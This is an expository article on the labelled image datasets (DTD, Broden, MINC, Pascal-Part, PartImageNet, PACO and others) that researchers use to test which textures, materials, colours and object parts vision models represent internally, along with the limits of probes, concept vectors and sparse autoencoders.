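# Datasets for testing what vision models represent: textures, parts, objects and scenes

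## Testing what a vision model represents with labelled images

A vision model is a neural network that computes an answer from an image, such as the name of an object or the kind of place shown. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers are good, but nobody specifies the intermediate steps, and people can learn little from reading the weights. To find out which visual properties a trained model encodes, researchers show it images whose contents people have labelled and compare its internal activity with the labels.

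The labels name concepts, which are visual properties or things that people can recognise and mark in images. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of this kind of work, lists scenes, whole objects, parts of objects, and properties such as texture, material and colour. Researchers usually divide concepts into four levels: texture ("striped"), part ("wheel"), object ("dog") and scene ("kitchen"), with colour and material at the same level as texture.

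Such tests can reveal concepts that the model was never trained to label. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. The training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane", yet one of the network's internal units was far more active on airplanes than on other things. On images from a different dataset, a simple cut-off on that unit's activity distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

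### Layers, units and activation maps

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the dominant design for vision when most of these tests first appeared, a layer contains many filters, which are small patterns of weights. The network applies each filter at every position, combining only the values in a small neighbourhood. This produces a grid with one value per position, which is high where the neighbourhood fits the pattern. A filter together with its output is called a unit, and the grid is the unit's activation map for that image.

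The airplane unit was in VGG-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 units. A unit in the first layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels. Each later layer combines the outputs of neighbouring units in the layer before it, so units near the end depend on much larger areas of the picture.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token (768 numbers in the smallest version) and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final state represents the whole image. Each layer then updates every token by self-attention, a weighted mixing of information from all the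 tokens. A unit here is one of the 768 numbers, and its values across the 196 patches again form an activation map, 14 by 14.

In a vision transformer, information can cross the whole image in the first layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured the reach of attention heads, the separate attention operations within each layer. In the lowest layers of transformers trained on very large datasets, some heads mixed nearby patches and others mixed distant ones. In the highest layers, every head attended across the whole image. Even so, a patch token in the final layer resembled the input at its own position more than the input elsewhere. An activation map from a transformer therefore gives some information about where a feature is in the image, though less reliably than a map from an early CNN layer.

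### The three steps of the test

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-step test and compares it to how neuroscientists study biological neurons. The researcher first chooses a set of concepts and a collection of images labelled for them. This collection, called the probe dataset, is typically not the data the model was trained on (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*). The researcher then runs every image through the model, without retraining it, and records the activations. Finally, the researcher measures how closely the activations match the labels for each concept.

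Take a photograph of a black cat on a striped sofa in a living room. At the four levels its labels might be:

| Level | Label | Area of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | striped | the sofa's upholstery |
| Part | leg, head | those parts of the cat |
| Object | cat, sofa | each animal or piece of furniture |
| Scene | living room | the whole picture |

The labelled areas overlap, so one pixel can have several labels. In the 2017 dataset, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

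In the second step, the researcher records the activation map of a single unit, for example one in a late CNN layer. The map is coarser than the photograph, so Bau and colleagues enlarge it to match. They then keep only the positions where the unit's activation is above a threshold that it exceeds at just 0.5% of positions across the dataset. In our photograph, the remaining region might cover the cat's head and little else.

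The third step compares this region with the area of every label. The 2017 measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the region and the label share divided by the area that either covers. In a single photograph, an active region on a black cat's head is consistent with "head", "cat", "black" and several other concepts, so the score adds up the areas over all the relevant images. White cats, dogs' heads and cats with their heads out of view help distinguish these concepts. The unit receives the label with the highest score. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show units with labels such as head, lamp, castle and stairway.

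The concepts chosen in the first step limit the results, because a unit that matches a clear concept missing from the dataset will score badly. Bau and colleagues took units that people could interpret from an older CNN, AlexNet, and asked raters whether the automatic label described the image patches on which each unit was most active. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the weak first-layer result to the dataset's colour and texture concepts, which could describe only a minority of the units well.

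### What can be matched with the labels

A single unit is the simplest thing to test, but many units respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers therefore also test combinations of units.

A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space, where each unit supplies one coordinate. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded a layer's activations for both, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector for "striped" is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

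A linear probe is the same sort of classifier used for a different purpose. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each layer contributes. Researchers measure the probe's accuracy on new images. If it can tell striped from unstriped images using only a layer's activations, those activations contain information about stripes in an easily accessible form.

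A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second network that represents a layer's activations with a few active features, or latents, from a large set, and it is trained to rebuild the original activations accurately from those few. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied an SAE to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, and expressed each token's 768 numbers with about eight of 32,000 latents. After training, researchers use labels to test what each latent corresponds to.

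The same layer can appear to represent many concepts or few, depending on which of these one tests. Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 units of an AlexNet layer with a random rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer, and the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. A count of matching units is therefore a poor measure of how much a layer encodes.

SAE latents show a similar gap. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched latents with human labels for the features of birds, and trained linear probes on the same activations for comparison. Every type of SAE scored well below the probes, even when up to three latents together could represent one concept. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the evidence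 that latents are easier to understand than units as inconclusive, and found that the standard measures of SAE interpretability disagreed with one another.

### Image-level and pixel-level labels

An image-level label, such as "contains a cat", applies to a whole picture. A pixel-level label marks which pixels belong to the cat, and the marked area is called a mask. The IoU comparison above needs masks, but concept vectors and linear probes usually need only image-level labels.

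Image-level labels can show that a unit is active in pictures that contain cats, but not that it is active on the cats. If most cats in the dataset lie on sofas, a unit for upholstery will match "cat" quite well. A mask reveals the mistake because the active region falls on the cushions. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) describes a similar problem in automatic naming, where a latent active on licence plates can be named "car" because the method matches it with descriptions of whole images. The paper instead compares latents and candidate names patch by patch.

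Concept vectors have the same weakness, which comes from their example pictures. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used synthetic images of simple coloured and textured shapes to show that a vector can encode more than its label. A "striped" vector may also represent "red", or stripes on the right-hand side of the picture, depending on the examples and the model's own associations.

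One way around the problem is to compare images that differ in a single labelled property. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make such pairs, for example a bird with a solid breast and the same bird with a spotted one. A latent that encodes the property should switch on or off between the two. For one common type of SAE, larger sets of latents matched the bird labels better up to a point, but their response to the edited pictures peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Much of the improved match must have come from things that accompany the property, such as the background or other features of the same species.

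Broden, the merged dataset used in the 2017 test, has masks for objects, parts and materials, but its texture and scene labels cover whole images. Its texture labels also come from a separate collection, so a living-room photograph in Broden would have no mask marking the sofa as striped. A unit or latent computed from a transformer's class token can only be tested against image-level labels, because the token has no position in the image.

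Testing with masks also assumes that a unit is active where the thing it encodes is. Self-attention weakens this assumption. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced the activity of SAE latents in a transformer back to the patches that produced it. One latent, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, while the evidence for it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and found few such displaced latents in the early layers, but about 14% at layer 22. They acknowledge that deciding which latents counted as displaced was subjective, so the rise with depth is more reliable than the exact share.

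In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found latents that are important for recognising particular animals but are active almost everywhere except on the animal. These latents become inactive when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors. A latent of this kind would look unrelated to "rabbit" if it were scored against masks, although its activity depends on a rabbit being there.

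### What a layer contains and what the model uses

Even a perfect match between activations and labels shows only that information about a concept can be read out of a layer, not that the model uses it. A probe might correctly read "striped" from the activations for our photograph even if the stripes had no effect on the model's answer, "living room". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the workings of neural networks, points out that a layer can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

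To test whether a model uses what its units represent, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In the 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues set chosen units to zero. When they removed the four most important units for "ski resort", which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 brought it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy across all 365 categories barely changed. In that network, units with sensible labels affected the output in ways that fitted the labels.

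Probes and interventions can also give opposite results. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on an empty grid. They used probes to read the count from individual tokens, and copied tokens from the model's run on one image into its run on another to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches' tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same patches, but copying their tokens could flip the answer. This is one small model on an artificial task, but it is enough to show that probe accuracy, whether high or low, does not establish whether a model uses the information.

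Interventions need their own controls, since damage almost anywhere in a network may lower its accuracy. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes a suitable comparison for vision-language models that answer questions about diagrams. The activations where probes perform best are corrupted, and the loss in correct answers is compared with the loss from corrupting other randomly chosen activations.

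Concept vectors allow a gentler intervention. Kim and colleagues computed how a class score would respond to a very small step along the vector, and reported the share of zebra pictures for which a step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". This measures an effect on the output, but Nicolson and colleagues warn that if the vector also encodes something besides stripes, the reported share includes the effect of that too. How the direction is fitted also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that, in experiments that included a toy transformer, ordinary least-squares probes recovered the target quantity but gave directions that failed when used for interventions. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly gave directions that worked when the strength of the penalty was chosen by testing interventions.

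## Datasets of textures, materials and colours

A texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as stripes, dots or cracks. The repetition can be as regular as wallpaper or as random as fur. *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2015) places pebbles between the two. In each case, large samples of the same texture have similar statistics, so a program can describe the texture by averaging small local measurements over the picture and ignoring where each one came from. This would not work for a face, because the positions of the eyes and mouth matter.

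Material is what a thing is made of, such as wood or glass. *Recognizing Material Properties from Images* (2018) credits the vision scientist Edward Adelson with first treating materials as distinct from objects and simple textures. Colour is the simplest property to label because every pixel has a colour, while a single pixel is too small to show a pattern and gives little information about a material.

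### Hard cases

On a brown, striped wooden board, "striped" describes the pattern, "wood" the material and "brown" the colour, and all three labels apply to the same pixels without conflict. None of these labels implies another. Cimpoi and colleagues give the example of veins, which occur in leaves as well as marble, but not in all marble.

Cimpoi and colleagues also measured how closely texture and material are related. They took 1,000 photographs of ten materials from the Flickr Material Database and recorded which of 47 texture words applied to each photograph. If C is the material and A is whether a particular word applies, knowing A reduces the uncertainty about C by the fraction I(A;C)/H(C), and knowing C reduces the uncertainty about A by I(A;C)/H(A). Here I(A;C) is the information A and C share, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They report averages of about 14% for the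 first fraction and 0.5% for the second.

Those figures cannot be right as printed. Ten equally common materials have an entropy of 3.3 bits, and a yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit. The shared information is the same in both fractions, so dividing it by H(C) must give the smaller one. The two numbers are probably swapped, in which case the conclusion that a single texture word gives very little information about the material still holds. Many words together give more. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues found in *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) that a classifier given only 47 scores, one per texture word, named the correct material for 53.1% of the database's photographs, compared with 10% for guessing.

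A photograph of a honeycomb shows a pattern of cells, but also an object, a material (wax) and a colour (yellowish brown). A unit that is active on the photograph could encode any of these. Pictures of other honeycombed things, such as wire mesh, would help to distinguish between them.

Crosswalks raise a related problem, because they are objects that people recognise by their stripes. Bau and colleagues show a unit in the fourth layer of an AlexNet that their method labelled "crosswalk" and a person labelled "horizontal lines". The person's label is more general, but we can't tell from the labels alone which is better. A fairer test would be to show the network striped shirts, window blinds, and images that combine the texture of one object with the shape of another.

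Whether a wall of windows is a texture or a group of objects depends on the viewing distance. The windows of an office block form a grid when seen from across the street, and "grid" is one of the 47 texture words in the Describable Textures Dataset. From a few metres away, each window is an object made partly of glass. The definition of texture does not specify how many times an object must repeat to form a pattern.

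Researchers separate texture, material and colour in different ways. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) groups colour with texture and includes the "stuff" labels of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, under material. Broden keeps texture, material and colour apart, so a count of "texture concepts" from one would not be comparable with a count from the other.

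### The Describable Textures Dataset

The 47 words come from the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), which Cimpoi and colleagues introduced in the 2013 paper. The words are adjectives such as "banded", "cobwebbed", "freckled", "knitted" and "zigzagged". DTD contains 5,640 images, 120 for each word, and supplies all of Broden's texture labels.

The vocabulary came from psychology, where Bhushan, Rao and Lohse had identified 98 English words for textures. Cimpoi and colleagues removed words that described the shape of a surface more than its look, such as "corrugated", and words without a clear visual feature, such as "messy". They then merged near-synonyms, so "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed" became one class. Their choices were not entirely consistent, since they kept "pleated" and "wrinkled", which describe the shape of a surface about as much as "corrugated" does.

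The researchers searched Google and Flickr for each word and related terms, and downloaded about 100,000 pictures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, removed images that were poor, watermarked or not almost completely filled by a texture. Three workers then voted on each remaining candidate, using a dictionary definition of the word and examples of correct and incorrect matches. For each word, the researchers checked the 200 or so candidates with the most votes and kept 120.

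This process gives every image one main label, but a marble slab can be veined, stratified and cracked at once. Cimpoi and colleagues therefore collected additional labels. Asking five workers about each of the other 46 words for every image would have required more than a million answers, so they asked the full set of questions about only twelve images per word and used the answers to estimate which other words tend to occur with it. For the remaining 108 images for each word, they asked only about the likely words, around ten per image. A statistical model combined the five answers to each question and gave less weight to unreliable workers.

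When tested on the images with complete labels, this shortcut found every applicable word for at least 75% of them, and for another 20% it missed an average of one word in four. So an image in DTD can show a texture that its labels omit, and a unit that correctly responds to cracks will sometimes be scored as wrong.

The additional labels also explain why Bau and colleagues report an average of 140 images for each texture in Broden, although DTD has 120 per word. The source code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released for building Broden reads DTD's file of joint labels, which lists every word that applies to an image. An image labelled both "veined" and "cracked" therefore counts towards both. At 140 images each, 47 textures make 6,580 labels on 5,640 images, or about one additional label for every six images.

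### What a whole-image texture label leaves out

A DTD label applies to the whole image, so Broden assigns it to every pixel. In a picture of dotted cloth, the area labelled "dotted" includes the gaps between the dots. If the dots take up a fifth of the picture, a unit active on exactly the dots would have an IoU of 0.2 with "dotted" on that image, while a unit active only on the plain cloth between them would have 0.8. Researchers can therefore use the label to check whether a unit is active on dotted pictures, but not whether it is active on the dots themselves.

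The images also show textures without their usual surroundings. Cimpoi and colleagues wanted this so they could study how to describe a texture separately from how to find it. But in most photographs, stripes are on an object such as a sofa or a shirt, and a unit that is active when stripes fill the frame may not be active when they cover only the object.

Broden's other images do not fill this gap, because Bau and colleagues calculate IoU for each concept only over images that have at least one label of the same category. For textures, those are the images from DTD. A unit could be active on car headlights throughout Broden's street scenes without lowering its score for "dotted".

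A "striped" concept vector fitted by comparing striped DTD images with ordinary photographs may partly encode the difference between flat close-ups and scenes with depth. Comparing them with DTD images of other textures instead would reduce this problem.

Some texture words are also closely tied to one kind of object or place. For *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020), Wu, Timm and Maji asked people to describe DTD's images in their own words. They discarded every image in the "freckled" and "potholed" classes because most showed human faces or roads and the descriptions contained few words about texture. A unit that encodes faces could therefore match "freckled" quite well in DTD.

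### Materials, with and without their surroundings

OpenSurfaces provides masks for materials. It is a collection of consumer photographs in which online workers outlined individual surfaces and recorded their properties (Bell, Upchurch and colleagues, 2013, *OpenSurfaces*). The same researchers later used it as the starting point for the Materials in Context Database, or MINC (Bell, Upchurch and colleagues, 2014, *Material Recognition in the Wild with the Materials in Context Database*). The Flickr Material Database is older and much smaller.

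| Dataset | Material classes | Size | What each label covers | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr Material Database | 10 | 1,000 images | the masked area | almost none |
| OpenSurfaces | 32 in Broden | about 105,000 outlined surfaces | the outlined area | the full photograph |
| MINC | 23 | 2,996,674 patches from 436,749 images | the centre of the patch | the rest of the patch |

The Flickr Material Database has 100 photographs for each material, including metal and foliage. Sharan and colleagues selected them by hand to cover a wide range of appearances. Bell and colleagues object that such "iconic" pictures do not prepare a model for ordinary scenes. The equal class sizes are an advantage in a probe dataset, and unlike DTD, the database has a mask for every image showing where the material is.

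In OpenSurfaces, workers chose which surfaces to outline, and they often chose common materials or prominent objects. Wood has nearly 20,000 examples and water only a few dozen. Much of each photograph has no material label, so a worker may have outlined a wooden table and left the wooden floor beneath it unmarked. When Cimpoi and colleagues measured how accurately a program labelled materials in these photographs, they ignored the unmarked pixels. Broden's scoring includes them, so a unit for wood scores lower for being active on the unmarked floor. According to a comment in Bau and colleagues' source code, ignoring unlabelled pixels is an option but "does not work that well".

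OpenSurfaces has also supplied some of the texture masks that DTD lacks. In the 2015 paper, Cimpoi and colleagues added texture words to 53,915 of its outlined surfaces, in 10,422 photographs. They used only the eleven words for which they found at least 100 surfaces. These include "banded", "checkered", "grid", "marbled" and "wrinkled", but not "striped" or "dotted". About half of the surfaces are smaller than 64 by 64 pixels, so they are hard to compare with the coarse activation maps of late layers. Broden takes its textures from DTD alone and does not use these labels.

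For MINC, Bell and colleagues wanted at least 10,000 examples of every material. Outlining that many would have been expensive, so they collected clicks instead. One group of workers picked out photographs containing a given material, a second clicked on the material in those photographs, and a third named the material at each clicked point without seeing the earlier answer. This produced 2.3 million labelled points at about a third of a cent each, and the outlines from OpenSurfaces provided another 655,000. The researchers cut a square patch around each point, with sides 23.3% as long as the photograph's shorter side.

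The classes are still uneven, from 564,891 patches of wood to 14,954 of wallpaper. *Deep Learning for Material recognition* (2020) describes a smaller version, MINC-2500, with 2,500 images in every category. Neither version is well suited to measuring IoU, because a MINC label is only guaranteed to be correct at the centre of the patch.

Material labels can be wrong because they come from people looking at photographs. The materials themselves are objective, as Cimpoi and colleagues say when they contrast them with subjective texture words. Bell and colleagues merged stone with concrete, granite with marble, and clear plastic with opaque plastic, because many workers could not tell them apart and many of the labels would otherwise have been wrong. Their final list also mixes several kinds of category. "Brick" and "tile" suggest a repeated pattern as well as a substance, "painted" describes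 a finish, and "sky" is not a material.

Researchers disagree about how much a material recogniser should rely on surroundings. Bell and colleagues argue that telling plastic from ceramic requires subtle cues or context, because both are often smooth and featureless. *Recognizing Material Properties from Images* argues that materials have visible properties of their own, which should be enough to recognise them in a small area.

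If most of the ceramic in a probe dataset is in bathrooms, a unit that matches "ceramic" may encode the room instead of the material. The problem is clearest for MINC's "sky" class, which models recognise largely from context, according to *Material Recognition from Local Appearance in Global Context* (2016). The paper also notes that many of MINC's images are real-estate photographs, which show a biased selection of materials. A network trained on MINC was significantly less accurate on another collection, even after the researchers retrained its final layer for the new categories. A probe that uses MINC alone could similarly find a "wood" unit that mainly encodes polished floors.

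### Naming the colour of each pixel

A program, rather than human annotators, labelled Broden's colours, giving each pixel one of eleven names: black, blue, brown, green, grey, orange, pink, purple, red, white or yellow. It uses a table that van de Weijer, Schmid and colleagues published in 2009, which lists how likely each name is for any mixture of red, green and blue. They estimated these likelihoods from the colours in pictures that Google Images returned for each name.

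The source code takes each pixel's red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 255, divides them by eight and drops the remainders. This leaves 32 levels per value and 32,768 possible combinations. The program then looks up the most likely colour name for the pixel's combination. It gives a pixel on the border between blue and green one name or the other, and does not record that the choice was close.

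This method takes little work, is consistent, and labels every pixel of every image. But the labels describe the colour in the photograph, which can differ from the colour of the surface. A white wall may be labelled grey in shadow, and orange or brown under a warm lamp. People usually allow for the lighting and call the wall white. The activity of a unit that also allowed for the lighting would match the table's labels less well than that of a unit responding to raw pixel values.

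Colours are far more common in Broden than other concepts. The average colour appears in 59,250 images, compared with 1,703 for the average material and 140 for the average texture. One reason is that the code that prepares the DTD images does not use the program's option to drop colours that cover only a small area. A single pink pixel is therefore enough for one of these images to count as containing pink.

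### Beyond a fixed list of words

In Broden, a picture from DTD can be labelled "dotted" and also have thousands of pixels labelled "red", but the labels do not record whether the dots or the background are red. Wu and colleagues collected free-text descriptions to capture such details. They showed each DTD image and its texture word to five people, and asked for at least five words about its texture, colour, shape, pattern, style or material.

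After checking the answers by hand, the researchers had 24,697 descriptions of 5,369 images. Most people wrote short phrases separated by commas, such as "spiralled, rounded, thick". The descriptions contain 22,435 different phrases, but the main tests use only the 655 that occur at least ten times in the training images, which is still far more than DTD's 47 words.

Wu and colleagues used the descriptions to test models that matched images with text. They generated artificial textures and changed one property at a time, for example the colour of the dots but not the background. The models recognised some properties of texture but failed on several combinations, including the colours of dots. This 2020 result is weak evidence about current models, but the method is still useful. A unit for "red dots" should respond differently to red dots on white and white dots on red, although both pictures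 contain dots and the same two colours.

Free-text descriptions include only what people noticed, so a missing phrase is weak evidence that the property is absent. The describers had also seen the DTD word, which may have made them more likely to use it. Each description still applies to a whole image, so "red dots" comes without a mask of the dots.

Generating images is another way to get past a fixed list. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) test whether concept vectors fitted to generated images are similar to those fitted to real ones, and whether the two kinds of image give similar explanations of a classifier's decisions. Their real images include 120 for each of 13 DTD textures, and images of all ten materials in the Flickr Material Database. They generated 200 images per concept with each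 of three image generators. They conclude that generated images could save much of the work of collecting examples, but that using them to analyse models still raises open questions.

Generated pictures can reproduce the limits of the older datasets. For textures, Astolfi and colleagues used a prompt that specifies a close-up in which the concept fills or dominates the frame, much as in DTD. For objects, they used one that specifies a natural setting. They classed the ten materials as textures, so they used the same prompt for "metal" as for "cracked", and it doesn't specify that the metal should be part of a car or a kitchen.

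## Datasets of object parts

A part is a piece of a larger thing that people can name separately, such as the wheel of a car or the handle of a mug. The same thing can be both a part and a whole, as a head is part of a cat but has its own ears and eyes. Dataset builders usually decide what counts as a part by choosing a list of objects and then listing each object's parts, so a head is a part because "cat" is on the list of objects.

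Datasets of object parts differ in which objects they cover. *Detect What You Can* (Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2014) introduced Pascal-Part, which covers people, animals, vehicles and a few household objects. *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) covers mostly animals. *PACO* (Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues, 2023) covers everyday objects such as books, chairs and kettles.

### Heads, windows and legs

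None of the three datasets includes houses, so testing for the windows of houses requires a collection of scenes with part labels, such as ADE20K. Pascal-Part has window labels for buses and cars. PartImageNet's only labels for car parts are body, tire and side mirror, so a car window presumably counts as body.

"Leg" is a harder case. Pascal-Part labels legs only on people and animals, because it outlines chairs and tables without dividing them into parts. PartImageNet has a "foot" label for four-legged animals but no "leg" label. Ramanathan and colleagues treat "dog-leg" and "chair-leg" as separate classes because the two look so different, which turns their 200 part names into 456 classes. Separate labels are more useful for testing a model. A researcher can merge them to check whether a unit responds to legs in general, but with a single "leg" label, they couldn't tell if the unit was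 active only on dogs.

Shared names can also mislead. *CALICO* (2024), which pairs objects that have a part name in common, warns that the parts themselves are sometimes not comparable. In PartImageNet, a bicycle has a "head", and snakes, boats and bottles all have a "body". The dataset uses 13 part names, but the same masks give 40 parts if the names are counted separately for each of its 11 groups of objects, and 609 if they are counted separately for each object class.

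### Pascal-Part

Chen and colleagues added part masks to PASCAL VOC 2010, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, to train a detector for animals that are twisted, partly hidden or small in the picture. The detector could use either a part or the whole animal. For example, it may recognise a cat's head when the body is curled up, or the whole cat when the head is too small to make out.

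The number of parts listed on Pascal-Part's web page, *pascal parts*, ranges from 24 for a person to none for boats, chairs, dining tables and sofas. A television has one, its screen. The page lists 10,103 images for training and validation and 9,637 for testing, but the download contains annotations only for the training and validation images. Later papers that give Pascal-Part's size as about 19,000 images probably counted both sets.

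Many of the names include a position, such as "left front leg" for a cat. These names suit a detector that estimates an animal's pose, but they poorly match a unit that is active on every leg. If a cat's four legs are all visible and equally large, a unit active on exactly those legs would have an IoU of 1 with a merged "leg" label, but only 0.25 with "left front leg". Researchers therefore usually merge the names before testing a network, as Bau and colleagues did for Broden. A few labels, such as the "left side" of a car, describe a view of the object more than a piece of it.

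### PartImageNet and PACO

PartImageNet (He et al.) labels the parts of objects in 158 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Of these classes, 118 are animals or other non-rigid things. The classes are grouped, and every class in a group has the same part labels, so all four-legged animals have a head, body, feet and tail. Because only some mammals have horns, annotators were told to count horns as part of the head instead of labeling them separately. A unit that is active only on horns will therefore match the "head" label, but not very well.

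The researchers kept only photographs with a single suitable object whose parts were in view, which left 24,095 images with 111,960 part masks. This made the labels cleaner, but the dataset has few of the crowded or partly hidden objects that appear in ordinary photographs. The researchers also could not write a rule for exactly where a head ends and a body begins, so they assigned each group of objects to one team of annotators. This should keep the boundary consistent among four-legged animals, but not necessarily between them and birds.

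PartImageNet has several published splits, and anyone training a linear probe on it has to choose among them. In the PartImageNet_Seg split, the training and test sets contain different images of the same classes, according to the repository of He and colleagues.

To choose part names for PACO, Ramanathan and colleagues searched the web for diagrams with queries such as "parts of a car". They kept the names of parts that are visible in most examples of the object and easy to tell apart. Annotators then drew 641,000 part masks on about 77,000 photographs and video frames, covering 75 kinds of object. Masks can overlap, as those of a door and its handle do. All the wheels of a car share one mask, so researchers can use the dataset to test whether a unit is active on wheels, but not whether it distinguishes front wheels from back wheels.

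PACO is the only one of the three with attribute labels. Annotators labelled 297,000 parts and 124,000 whole objects from a list of 29 colours, 10 patterns and markings, 13 materials and 3 levels of reflectance. A researcher can therefore look for a unit that is active on red handles but not on other red things, which is impossible with texture labels that cover whole images. However, Klotz and colleagues point out that an SAE can split a combination such as "striped belly" into one latent for stripes and another for the belly region, neither of which matches the label well alone.

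The parts in PACO are very uneven in number, with more than 6,500 book covers but fewer than five kettle cables. Many images also contain objects that nobody outlined. For each kind of object, Ramanathan and colleagues list images that certainly do not contain it, and score its parts only on those images and on images where annotators marked the object. A test that counted every unlabelled pixel in PACO as "not a wheel" would have the same problem that Broden has with unmarked wooden floors.

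### Part datasets from 2025 and 2026

In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended part labels to all 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet, with 100 images per class. They took part names from Wikidata, an online knowledge base, when available. For example, Wikidata lists a handle, a striker and a hammerhead for a hammer. For other classes, they asked volunteers which parts seemed important. Nobody found a sensible way to divide a flatworm, so its only labeled part is the whole animal. A unit that matches this "part" is therefore matching an object.

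The new dataset does label rams' horns, and it records that the horn is part of the head, one of 317 such relations. But Li and colleagues reused the older PartImageNet masks for 90 classes, so the level of detail still varies. All the images also come from ImageNet's training set, so the activations of a model trained on ImageNet may fit the labels better than they would on new photographs.

| Dataset | Object classes | Images | Parts, counted per object class | Attributes |
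|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part | 20, of which 16 have parts | 10,103 released | 193 | none |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 24,095 | 609 | none |
| PACO | 75 | about 77,000 | 456 | 55 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | 100,000 | about 3,300 | none |

*PARTONOMY* (2025) converts Pascal-Part, PartImageNet and PACO into questions for models that take images and text, and adds a core set with four times as many part labels as PACO. The older datasets are also still used directly. *PartConcepts* (2026) describes benchmarks with 116 parts from Pascal-Part and 234 from ADE20K, alongside PartImageNet.

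### How many parts had a matching filter in 2016

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) used Pascal-Part to test an AlexNet trained to detect objects. They merged parts whose names differed only by position and dropped the smallest and rarest parts, which left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object.

For each filter, they traced every peak in the activation map back to the square of the image it depended on. In the last convolutional layer this square covered most of the object, so they trained a small regression model for each filter and part to move and resize the square to fit the part. A detection counted as correct if the resulting box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a box around the part. They scored filters by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a filter finds most examples of a part with few false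 alarms. They also searched for combinations of filters that worked well together.

In the last convolutional layer, the best single filter for each part had an average precision of 6.1 without the regression and 19.0 with it. Combining filters raised this to 24.2. Only 34 of the 105 parts exceeded 30, the level the researchers required for a match. Seventy-one parts met a looser standard, which required finding more than half of a part's examples and ignored false alarms. Many filters therefore responded to a part but also to much else. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers tested the network only on crops around the right kind of object, with a little background, taken from the network's training images.

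For each filter and kind of object, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked annotators to look at the ten pictures that activated the filter most. On average, 7% of the filters matched some part of a given object. By this test, 59 of the Pascal-Part parts had a matching filter, compared with the 34 above, because a filter's ten strongest responses include few of its false alarms. Annotators also named 29 parts that Pascal-Part lacks, such as a car's fender. One filter was active on the wheels of cars, the legs of cows and the paws of cats, so it would have been labelled "wheel" if it had been tested only on cars.

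The count comes from one early CNN and does not apply to current models. Benou and Riklin Raviv have since matched SAE latents with PartImageNet's masks in CLIP, a vision transformer trained together with a text encoder to match images with captions. For each part, they chose the best match among 8,192 latents, suppressed it inside the part's mask, and measured the effect on a classifier built from the latents. For the body of a snake, the probability of the predicted class fell by up to 16.7% on average. Across the dataset, suppressing the same latents outside the masks had much less effect. They picked a latent for every part, even if the match was poor, so their results do not update the earlier count of 34 out of 105.

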